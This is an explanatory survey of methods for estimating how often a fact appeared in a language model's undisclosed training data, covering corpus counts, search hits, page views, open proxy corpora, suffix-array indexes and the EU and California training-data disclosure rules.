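# Estimating how often a fact appeared in a language model's undisclosed training data

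## What is being counted, and what is known about closed training data

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which get their values mainly during a stage called pretraining. In this stage, the network processes a very large collection of text, the training corpus, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can complete "The capital of France is" correctly, although nobody entered that fact by hand. Later training stages use additional text to turn the model into an assistant.

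Experiments with controlled repetition show that how often the training corpus stated a fact affects how well the model recalls it. For most leading models, nobody outside the company can look up that frequency. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, built partly for this reason. It reports that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even its size, and that the developers of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen released their models' weights but not the data. The term *closed model* covers any model whose training corpus is not public, whether or not its weights are. Outsiders have to estimate how often a fact appeared, and the estimate depends heavily on what they choose to count.

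### Five counts for one fact

A *fact* is a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Prince Harry, mother, Princess Diana", regardless of wording. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used this example in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, where they tried to infer from a model's internals how often such names occurred in its training text.

The crudest method is to count an exact string. A search for "Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana" finds only that sentence, and few people writing in English would word the fact that way. They write that Harry was twelve when his mother died, or mention "Diana's younger son". The count can therefore be near zero for a fact that appears in the corpus thousands of times.

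Counting one name alone has the opposite fault, because it includes pages that don't state the fact. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, the open corpus on which the research group EleutherAI trained GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues list this figure beside both Prince William and Prince Harry because it counts only their mother's name. The count includes articles about landmines and wedding dresses but misses pages that call her only Lady Di.

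Most research therefore uses the *co-occurrence count*, the number of passages that contain both the subject and the object. Merullo and colleagues use it because earlier work by Hady Elsahar and others found it a fairly accurate proxy for statements of the fact. However, it also includes passages that don't state the fact. A report of Diana's funeral may name both her and Harry without giving their relation, and a page denying that Harry was her son counts as much as a page affirming it. The count also depends slightly on the size of the passage. Training software cuts documents into blocks of fixed length, so a long article may have Harry in one block and Diana in another. When Merullo and colleagues compared counts per block with counts per document on Dolma, the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94, which means that whole documents gave slightly inflated counts.

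These three are all kinds of *corpus count*, the number of times a string or a pair of names occurs in a body of text. Anyone who has the text and a search index can compute one. Counting every statement of the fact, in any paraphrase and any language, is much harder because it requires working out, for example, that "his late mother" refers to Diana. Even a perfect count of that kind would describe only the collection of text and not the training run that shaped the model.

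### Exposure

*Exposure* is the number of times the model was actually trained on text stating the fact. For a fact *f* it is a sum over documents *d*:

*E*(*f*) = Σ *s*(*d*, *f*) × *n*(*d*)

Here *s*(*d*, *f*) is the number of times document *d* states fact *f*, in any wording, and *n*(*d*) is the number of times training used the document. The sum runs over everything the developer collected or generated. A corpus count in effect replaces *s* with the number of string matches and sets every *n* to 1. The invented numbers below show how much a corpus count can differ from this sum.

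| Documents stating the fact (invented figures) | Number | Statements in each | Times used | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that a quality filter deletes | 600 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate copies of one news story, deleted | 299 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The copy of that story that survives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other web pages | 90 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Encyclopedia articles, which the developer repeats | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
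| Rewrites of those articles by another model | 50 | 2 | 1 | 100 |

The collected text contains 1,010 statements of the fact (the rewrites did not exist when the developer gathered it), and exposure is 271. An outsider cannot get from one number to the other by rescaling, because the ratio between them varies from fact to fact. Suppose a second fact occurs only in 20 encyclopedia articles, twice in each, and those articles get the same treatment of four passes and five rewrites apiece. Its corpus count is 40 and its exposure is 360. The second fact is about 25 times rarer than the first in the collected text, but the model saw it more often in training.

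The adjustments made in practice are large. Soldaini and colleagues reduced about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11. Most of the raw text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the first stage of processing cut that part from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. An English-language filter alone removed 61.7% of the data by size, including nearly every statement of a fact in French or Hindi. Deduplication removed about 70% of paragraphs, mostly page headers and menus. A later rule, which removed paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, marked 22.73% of characters for deletion. Such rules remove some facts more often than others. An entry in an online family tree reading "Mother: Princess Diana" would be removed because it has no full stop, while the same fact in a newspaper sentence would stay. The Dolma software can also increase a source's weight by reading its files several times.

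These details about Dolma are available because its makers documented them. For closed models, synthetic text is probably the hardest term to guess. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company generated training data with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used specialised models to add material in domains and languages where data is scarce. OpenAI does not give the volume of this data. If the added material restates facts, it may most increase exposure to those that look rare on the open web.

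### Who wants the number, and which one

Anyone testing whether a model reasons has to rule out recall. A model that names Prince Harry's maternal grandmother may have combined two facts, who his mother was and who her mother was, or it may have been trained on a sentence that gives the answer outright. The relevant count is how often the training data states the full answer, because high counts for the two separate facts don't show whether the model could have recalled it.

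A related worry is benchmark leakage, in which the questions and answers from a fixed test set appear in the training text. A high score on the test may then reflect memory. The Dolma toolkit can check for this before training by flagging documents that match test examples. Outsiders cannot run that check on a closed model, and they usually care less about exactly how often a test example appeared than about whether it appeared at all.

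Privacy and copyright claims also tend to start with whether the material appeared in the training data at all, but they concern different counts. If a chatbot reveals someone's home address, the person is harmed whatever the wording, so paraphrases count as well as exact matches. A novelist's complaint is mainly about the wording, so string matches are more relevant to copyright claims and paraphrases less so.

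People also try to explain a model's claims or leanings by what its corpus contained. Soldaini and colleagues mention social biases in pretraining data as one reason for openness. A single count is rarely enough for this purpose. If a model favours one account of a disputed event, the useful quantity is how often that account appeared relative to its rivals, summed over many loosely similar statements. This is the least well-defined of all these uses, and the one where the choice of search terms can most easily determine the answer.

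### Levels of access

The methods available to an outsider depend on how much of the model they can inspect. With *text-only access*, they see only the text the model produces, like any user of a chat service. *Probability access* adds the probabilities of tokens, so they can see whether the model gives "Diana" a probability of 0.98 or 0.60 after "Prince Harry's mother is Princess" (the figures are again invented). Some commercial interfaces supply these probabilities, often only for the few most likely tokens. With *open weights*, the outsider has all the model's parameters and can compute any probability and examine the network's internal activity while it processes a name.

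### How to score an estimate

Researchers test estimation methods on open models, where they can look up the true corpus counts, and they use a few different scores.

One measure of accuracy is the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count. For "Princess Diana" in the Pile, any estimate from about 2,709 to 270,940 would pass. This test is lenient, to a degree that depends on the data. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, guessing the average co-occurrence count for every pair of names passed between 57% and 67% of the time, because most of the true counts were close together. A method that scores 70% on such data is therefore only a little better than guessing the average.

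*Rank correlation* (Spearman's) measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. With *n* items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. If an estimate ranks four facts correctly except for swapping two neighbours, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. The measure depends only on order, so estimates that are all a hundred times too high still score 1.

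Researchers call the task of determining whether a text was in the training data *membership inference*. The usual score for a membership inference test is the *AUC*, short for area under the curve, which is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen text from the training data higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With 100 texts of each kind there are 10,000 pairs, and a test that orders 7,000 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.7. Because the AUC averages over lenient and strict cutoffs, anyone who wants to make an accusation also needs the *false positive rate*, which is the share of texts outside the training data that the test wrongly flags as being in it. At a rate of 5%, a test run on 1,000 passages that the developer never used would wrongly flag about 50.

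### What developers must publish

The European Union's AI Act is one of two laws that now oblige developers to describe their training data. It requires a public summary from everyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those who release models under open-source licences. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format of the summary. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

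The form is deliberately coarse. For text, a provider picks one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider also names any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by volume of content (smaller companies may list fewer). To protect trade secrets, the European Commission did not ask for the exact mix of sources or for individual works, and the AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

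In practice, companies have published less than the form asks for. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" and named one dataset, Common Crawl. Where the form asks for domain names, the company listed categories such as legal and government resources and "region-specific portals". *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found that most providers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none identified the websites they had crawled themselves. The version matters because Common Crawl consists of dated snapshots, and a training set may include only some of them. Dolma used 25 of the 97 that existed at the time. By early December 2026, AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries, plus another 46 models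 that AIAL judged to need a summary but that had none. AIAL gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It gave its highest grades to small developers such as the French company Pleias, and it reports that the AI Office is looking into compliance.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, lists twelve topics for a "high-level summary", including the sources or owners of the datasets, any cleaning or modification, and any use of synthetic data. Developers may give the number of data points "in general ranges". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in a few paragraphs. It gives the total as "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset. Anthropic's first filing was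 similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's law on disclosing training data. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to block the law because xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force in the meantime, but it contains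 no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general statute on unfair competition.

Neither law yields a count for a fact, and stricter compliance would not change that. The exposure formula requires two numbers for every document, and the summaries include neither. The size bands describe the corpus as a whole, and the top one has no upper limit. A complete list of domains and Common Crawl snapshots would show where statements of the fact might have come from, which would help in choosing an open corpus to search instead. It would not show which pages the filters removed, how often the rest were repeated in training, or what model-generated text was added. On particular content, neither regime goes further than the Commission's notice, which recommends that providers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected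 content from a domain missing from the published list. The answer would be a yes or no for a website.

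## Counts from the web: search hits, page views and knowledge-graph links

Researchers who could not see a model's training text have used three kinds of public count as proxies for how often a name occurred in it. These counts exist for almost any well-known name. A search engine estimates how many pages contain the name, and Wikipedia publishes how often people open the article about it. Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores facts as links between entries (a structure called a knowledge graph), and anyone can count the links at an entry.

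Search hits are informative if the developer's text resembles the search engine's index, so that a phrase on many indexed pages is also in many training documents. Page views record reading, so using them assumes that people write most about the subjects they look up most. Using knowledge-graph links assumes that volunteers record more facts about things that other people write more about. Of the three, only a search query can include both the subject and the object of a fact. Page views and links are counted for a person or thing as a whole, so Prince Harry's article has the same number of views whether the question is who his mother was or how tall he is.

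### Search hits

Linguists counted search hits long before large language models existed, because even a corpus of 100 million words lacks many ordinary phrases. Keller and Lapata (2003), in *Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams*, tested whether the web could supply the missing frequencies. They took 270 word pairs, such as "guilty verdict" and "television broadcast", from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word sample of British writing and speech, and looked up each pair on the search engines Google and AltaVista. Pearson's correlation between the logarithms of the hit counts and the logarithms of the corpus counts was between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on the type of phrase. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

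For comparison, Keller and Lapata counted the same phrases in 350 million words of American news. These counts correlated with the British corpus counts at 0.67 to 0.81, about as well as web hits did. Hits also predicted people's plausibility judgments better than the British counts did (0.62 to 0.70 against 0.49 to 0.57). The web's advantage was greatest for rare phrases. For each type of phrase, they tested 90 that did not occur in the British corpus. At most nine of these had no hits on a given search engine, while 76 to 82 were missing from the news corpus.

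Keller and Lapata knew that their counts were noisy. Google ignored punctuation, so a search for "hungry prey" also matched pages where one sentence ended in "hungry" and the next began with "Prey". The engines counted pages, so a page that used a phrase ten times added only one to the total. Kilgarriff, in *Googleology is Bad Science* (2007), objected more fundamentally that the numbers were arbitrary. When he repeated 30 queries a day later, nine of the counts differed by more than 10%, and six differed by a factor of two. He attributed this to queries reaching different computers at different points in the update cycle. Google's interface for automated queries also gave much lower counts than its website, one-eighteenth as large for a substantial number of words. According to *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019), engines may also estimate totals from a sample of their index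 and count pages they know only through links from other pages.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis found a far larger error, which he describes in *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results* (2015). On 1 January 2015, Google reported about 2,840,000 results for the exact phrase "it is you who are mad" but returned 40. On 19 January it reported 119,000 and returned 28. When Davis asked Google to include similar results it had omitted, it reported 2,760,000 and returned 50. He allowed that the reported figure might be closer to the truth than the number of results returned. Even so, the figures first reported on 1 and 19 January differ by a factor of 24.

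Hits can still rank phrases very well if the phrases differ enough in frequency. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) compared Google hits with true counts in four large open corpora, including the Pile and Dolma, and found rank correlations between 0.954 and 0.961. The correlation was 0.583 for BookCorpus, a much smaller collection of books that lacks many of the phrases, and excluding the missing phrases raised it to 0.88.

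Their phrases were unusually easy to rank. They ranged from "the film" to "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", and almost any count would put those two in the right order. Phrases in the rarest group averaged nearly 12 tokens and those in the most common group just over one, so sorting by length alone would probably have recovered much of the ranking. If three phrases occur 50, 50,000 and 50 million times, counts that are off by up to a factor of 24 in either direction will still rank them correctly. Errors of that size could put three minor politicians whose names occur 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 times in any order.

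Hit counts are also becoming hard to obtain. Google moved them from the main results page to a "Tools" menu in May 2024, and by November they had disappeared for some users, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Dropping Results Count After Moving It Under Search Tools* (2024). Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, called the counts "really broad estimates" and said they do not necessarily measure popularity, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024).

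Large studies depend on automated search services, and these are closing too. Microsoft retired its public Bing search interfaces on 11 August 2025. The equivalent Google service, which Deshmukh and colleagues used, accepts no new customers and will end on 1 January 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API*. The replacements described in Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* cover up to 50 chosen websites, and anyone who needs to search the whole web must contact the company. From January 2027, repeating these studies will require an arrangement with Google or extensive manual copying.

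### Search hits and GPT-4's memory of novels

While both services were still open, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, compared search hits with the behaviour of a closed model, GPT-4. They measured what the model remembered with a test they called *name cloze*, which requires only text access. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens from works of fiction, choosing passages that contained one character's name and no other names, then hid the name and asked the model to supply it. In one passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator curses somebody for sending her to an interview without a biography of the man she is to meet, and the hidden name is "Kate".

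Someone who has not read the book has almost no way to work this out. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and scored zero. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on text from the book, although that text could be quotations rather than a full copy.

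Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 passages from each of 571 books from 1749 to 2020. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter novel. It averaged 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States.

They then took a ten-word string from each of ten passages per book, searched for the exact strings, and averaged the number of results. They did the same in the Pile and in C4, an open corpus of filtered web pages. The table gives the rank correlation between these averages and GPT-4's accuracy.

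| Books | Google | Bing | C4 | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1928, mostly out of copyright | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| After 1928, mostly in copyright | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Chang and colleagues attribute the lower figures for later books partly to there being fewer copies online. Many of the matches for these books came from quotations on sites such as Goodreads and from study aids such as LitCharts. *A Game of Thrones* was among the 20 copyrighted books that GPT-4 completed best, although strings from it averaged only 41 results, against 279 for *Anne of Green Gables*. A developer can include a novel that hardly appears on the open web by training on a collection of whole books, such as Books3, which is part of the Pile.

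Even the correlation of 0.74 does not show that GPT-4 learned the older novels from the pages that Google found. Chang and colleagues suspect that a novel's popularity increases both its search hits and GPT-4's recall of it. Many people read *Moby Dick*, so websites host copies of it, scholars quote it in journals that search engines do not index, and collections of digital books include it, perhaps several times. The text could have entered the training data from any of these sources. Hits would then correlate with recall even if the developer had never used the pages that Google found.

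Search hits are good enough for ranking books as long as a book's popularity affects both its hits and how often its text appears in the training data. This no longer holds when a developer obtains text for reasons unrelated to popularity, for example by licensing a publisher's whole catalogue, including novels that few people read. Those are often the cases an auditor most wants to find. The study also can't compare hits with true counts, because GPT-4's training data is secret. It shows that hits agree with what the model remembers, which depends on the model as well as the data. Given the same passages from Jane Austen's *Emma*, the older ChatGPT model scored 10% and GPT-4 scored 70%.

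### Page views

Research on factual recall more often uses Wikipedia page views, which *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) calls the standard proxy for popularity. The practice mostly follows a 2023 study by Alex Mallen and others, which found that models answer questions more accurately when the subject's page gets more views. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, sorts subjects into three bands by monthly views and treats the bands as levels of frequency in the undisclosed training data of Meta's Llama 3.

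Some of the support for this proxy is indirect. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that 22 models assign to each name on its own. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. This links page views to the models' behaviour, but the comparison does not include the training text.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, made the comparison with the training text. They used OLMo 3, a model family from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the full training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens, and counted names in it with an index that can look up any string. They call this corpus count exposure. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types at random from Wikidata: people, places, organisations, works of art and products.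 For each entity, they added up the occurrences of its name and aliases, after using GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the United States. They kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest in each type, 2,000 in all.

Mozafari and colleagues compared these counts with total page views from July 2015, when the records begin, to the end of 2024, the cutoff date of the training text. The rank correlation averaged 0.755 across the five entity types. It averaged 0.10 among the 200 rarest entities of each type and 0.41 among the 200 most common.

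The way they chose the sample explains much of this difference. Suppose that a proxy places all 200 common people above all 200 rare ones but orders each group at random. In a group of *m* items, a random order gives an average Σ*d*² of *m*(*m*² − 1)/6. Adding the two groups together and putting *n* = 2*m* into the formula for rank correlation gives:

1 − (*m*² − 1)/(4*m*² − 1)

For *m* = 200 this is 0.75. A proxy could therefore match the overall result almost exactly even if it could not distinguish one famous person from another. Page views partly ordered the entities within the groups. If they had also separated the groups perfectly, the overall figure would have been about 0.81. The actual figure was lower, so some rare entities must have had more views than some common ones.

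The correlations within the groups have the opposite bias. Each group covers only one end of the distribution, and small disturbances can change the order of entities whose true counts are close together. The study leaves out the middle 4,600 entities of each type, so it does not measure the correlation for a random sample of names. That correlation probably lies between the overall figure and those within the groups.

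The averages also hide large differences between types. Among the most common entities, page views correlated with the counts at 0.70 for places but 0.16 for works of art, possibly because titles often consist of ordinary words, so a string search also counts passages unrelated to the work.

### Asking the model which name is better known

Mozafari and colleagues also tried to get the ranking from the model itself, using OLMo at two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In one version, they asked the model to rate an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three answers. In the other, they asked which of two entities was more popular and took the majority of three answers. They turned these choices into a single ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. It gives each entity a strength *s*, sets the probability that entity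 *i* is chosen over entity *j* at *sᵢ*/(*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*), and finds the strengths that best fit the choices. The paired version took about 4.8 million prompts.

| Rank correlation with corpus counts | All entities | 200 rarest of each type | 200 commonest of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Rating from 0 to 1,000, smaller model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
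| Paired comparison, smaller model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Rating from 0 to 1,000, larger model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Paired comparison, larger model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

With the larger model, paired comparisons did better than page views in every column. The choice of sample affects these figures in the same way, so 0.795 also overstates how well paired comparisons work. The improvement among rare entities is more interesting, because page views were almost uninformative there. Still, a correlation of 0.31 leaves the order of any two rare names very uncertain.

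Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the model's judgments follow the training counts more closely than they follow page views. Their correlations don't quite establish this, because every correlation in the table is with the corpus counts. The comparison also requires the correlation between the judgments and the page views, which they do not report.

Paired comparison needs only a model's text output, so an outsider could try it on a closed model. How well it would work there is unknown, because the only test so far used two models trained on the same corpus. Another problem is that the model is asked about popularity rather than frequency. A model trained on one article about a singer who sold 40 million records could reasonably rate the singer as popular, even if the name rarely appeared in the training data. A product with a dull name and thousands of online listings might be rated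 as unpopular even though its name appeared often.

### Links in a knowledge graph

The evidence for link counts is weaker. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, compared them with counts from Dolma as part of a study of whether models recognise a fact equally well in both directions. For each entity in Wikidata5M, a large subset of Wikidata, they counted the Wikidata facts that had it as subject or object, and the number of times its names appeared in Dolma. The logarithms of the two counts had a Pearson correlation of 0.291 and a rank correlation of 0.255. A linear fit on the logged link counts therefore explains only about 8.5% of the variance in the logged Dolma counts.

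Some of this mismatch may come from the Dolma counts. He and colleagues added up the counts for all the names that Wikidata lists for an entity and, unlike Mozafari and colleagues, did not describe removing ambiguous names. If those names were kept, an obscure person whose name is also a common word would get a very high count.

But links also measure something different from the amount of text about a subject. A volunteer can import a catalogue of asteroids and give each one a dozen links, although hardly anyone has written a sentence about most of them. A scandal can stay in the newspapers for a year and add only one or two links to a politician's entry.

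The proxies do not agree well with one another either. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares three figures for the same entities: the number of verified facts that point to the entity in a knowledge graph, its page views in 2024, and how often its name occurs in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. The rank correlations were 0.24 between links and views, 0.31 between links and text, and 0.35 between views and text. An entity that a researcher calls rare by one of these figures could often be called common by another.

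### Rankings and numbers

A proxy can rank names when the gaps between them are large compared with its errors. Page views will almost certainly put Princess Diana above a county councillor, and the training corpus of nearly any general-purpose English model will have the same order. The evidence supports little confidence in the order when the gap is small, as it may be between two councillors or two princesses. Comparisons within one type of entity are safer, because the difference between what people read about and what they write about may vary by type, for example between places and works of art.

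Ranking facts is harder than ranking names, because famous people have obscure facts attached to them and a proxy based on the name alone ranks every fact about a person equally. Gottesman and colleagues labelled the people and things mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, then trained models on it. They compared several predictors of whether a model with a billion parameters would answer a factual question correctly: page views for the subject, page views for the answer, the number of passages mentioning either one, and the number mentioning both. The number mentioning both, called the co-occurrence count, tracked accuracy best. The pattern also held for models trained on more than Wikipedia. A web search for both names together is therefore a closer proxy for the fact than a search for one name, but it has the same faults as other hit counts.

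None of these proxies can give an absolute count, because even a perfect correlation leaves the scale unknown. The scale also varies with the search engine and the type of word pair. In Keller and Lapata's data, Google's counts averaged 1,306 times the British corpus counts for adjective-noun pairs and 1,064 times for verb-object pairs. For AltaVista, the factors were 665 and 550.

Someone who knew the true counts for a sample of phrases could fit a line and use it to convert hits into counts for the rest, but the estimates would be rough. In Keller and Lapata's best case, with a correlation of 0.85, they would typically be off by a factor of about 2.3, and for roughly one phrase in 20 by a factor of more than 5. The phrases in that case occurred between one and about 155 times in the corpus, so an error of a factor of 5 in either direction covers much of that range.

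For a closed model, researchers have no true counts to fit the line to. They can fit it on an open corpus such as Dolma, but the line then converts hits into Dolma counts and doesn't account for another developer's filtering, repetition or synthetic text. If the open corpus is searchable, the proxy is also unnecessary, because researchers can look up the name directly.

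## Counts from open corpora used in place of the hidden one

Several large training corpora are openly available, including the Pile, C4, RedPajama, Dolma and the collection Ai2 used to train its OLMo 2 models. Researchers who cannot see a closed model's training text can count how often a name or phrase appears in one of these and use that count as an estimate. An open corpus used this way is a *proxy corpus*. Its counts are exact and repeatable, unlike search engine hit counts. Their usefulness depends on how well the name or phrase represents the fact and how closely the open corpus resembles the hidden one.

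### How an index counts

Scanning a whole corpus for every query is too slow. When He and colleagues looked up 100 names in Dolma on 64 processors, a plain scan took 20 hours and an index took 20 minutes. Most such indexes use a *suffix array*, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow.

Take the sentence "Diana saw Harry and Harry saw William" and treat each word as a token. Seven stretches of text, called suffixes, run from one of the words to the end of the sentence. In alphabetical order they are:

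| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and Harry saw William |
| 2 | 1 | Diana saw Harry and Harry saw William |
| 3 | 3 | Harry and Harry saw William |
| 4 | 5 | Harry saw William |
| 5 | 2 | saw Harry and Harry saw William |
| 6 | 6 | saw William |
| 7 | 7 | William |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 1, 3, 5, 2, 6, 7. The computer does not store the right-hand column, because it can read each suffix from the original text.

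Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other, so the occurrences of any string form a single block of rows. Counting "Harry" takes two searches. One finds the first row of the block (row 3) and the other finds the first row after the block (row 5), so the count is 5 − 3 = 2. For "Harry saw", the searches return rows 4 and 5, so the count is 1. For "Harry left", which would fall between rows 3 and 4, both searches return row 4, so the count is 0.

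Both are binary searches, which compare the string with the middle row, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the boundary, and repeat. Seven rows need three comparisons, and a trillion need only about 40. A common string takes no longer to count than a rare one, because the computer only has to find the two ends of the block.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array to index 5 trillion tokens from four corpora: Dolma (3 trillion), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion). The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. The RedPajama index is about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the index can stay on disk.

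The older method stored a table of every n-gram (a sequence of *n* tokens) with its count. For a corpus of RedPajama's size, a table of five-token sequences alone would fill 28 terabytes and would not include counts for longer phrases, whereas a suffix array can be used to count phrases of any length.

Compression makes the index smaller still. In *Koala*, Vu, He and colleagues (2023) used a compressed suffix array to index most of the training data of OPT, an early open-weight model from Meta. Their index of the Wikipedia text took 13 gigabytes, slightly less than the text itself. The index that He and colleagues built for Dolma's 11 terabytes of text took 4 terabytes.

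### Public indexes and searches beyond the exact string

Liu and colleagues offer infini-gram through a website and a programming interface. Yanai Elazar and others released an older alternative, What's in My Big Data, in 2023. It uses the search software Lucene, which keeps an inverted index that lists the documents containing each word. Both tools match only exact strings. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) report that the Lucene-based indexes of training corpora have gone offline or require users to host them. To their knowledge, infini-gram's interface is now the only public, searchable index of a corpus on this scale.

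Researchers who don't want to depend on one service can build their own index. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *QuCo-RAG* that indexing OLMo 2's corpus of about 4 trillion tokens requires 28 terabytes of disk space and 100 hours on 128 processors.

Ruckdeschel and colleagues built InfiniSearch on top of infini-gram to find relevant documents whose wording differs from the question's. For a question about vicarious trauma, a language model generates synonyms such as "compassion fatigue" and related terms such as "burnout prevention". The software combines these terms into queries with AND and OR, allows the words of a phrase to be up to ten tokens apart, and uses two small models to rank the documents it retrieves.

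The suggested terms were tested on 301 questions for which relevant documents were already known. Searching for the key terms of the question found 69.6% of the relevant documents on average. Adding synonyms raised this to 82.3%, and adding related terms raised it to 85.0%. However, the full set of terms matched an average of 3.8 million documents per question, of which about 228 were relevant. InfiniSearch therefore caps the number of matches it retrieves, at 40,000 in these experiments, and ranks those. It is also slow. On an index of 33 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of OLMo 2's corpus, the first stage took a median of 33 seconds per question.

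The result is a list of promising documents, but a researcher could get a rough count by reading a random sample of the matches. If a search returned 20,000 passages and 30 of 200 sampled passages stated the fact, the estimate would be 3,000, with a 95% range of roughly 2,000 to 4,000. The estimate would still miss any statement that the suggested terms failed to match.

### Names that string searches miss or confuse

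An exact search can miss a name because of trivial differences in the text. Infini-gram compares tokens, and Ruckdeschel and colleagues point out that a tokenizer may encode "Great" differently when a quotation mark comes directly before it. Differences in capitalization and misspellings also cause missed matches. Aliases and shared names cause larger errors, and correcting for one tends to worsen the other.

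Gottesman and colleagues measured these errors on English Wikipedia by comparing string searches with *entity linking*, in which software identifies the person or thing each mention refers to. Their software combined hyperlinks added by Wikipedia's editors, a linking model that compares the context of a mention with descriptions of the candidates, and coreference resolution, which connects expressions such as "the team" or "his hometown" to a name elsewhere in the document. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, it linked one "Buffalo" to his team, the Buffalo Bills, and another to the city.

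For 1,000 entities, Gottesman and colleagues retrieved passages by linking and by several kinds of string search. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge up to 100 passages per entity and method. Linking found more correct passages than the string searches for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the type of string search. More than 97% of the passages retrieved by linking concerned the entity, even when the search returned many passages. That share fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name, which resembles infini-gram, and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases.

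Adding aliases made the string searches worse because some aliases more often refer to something else. The aliases for Buffalo, New York, include "The Queen City" and "City of Light", which more often mean Cincinnati and Paris. If only 27% of a name's 10,000 matches were correct, about 7,300 would be about something else.

Linking at this quality takes a lot of computing time. The linking and coreference steps took five days on eight high-end graphics processors for 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, processing Dolma on the same machines would take about 11 years. Most web pages also lack the hyperlinks added by editors, and those links contributed more to the results than any other source.

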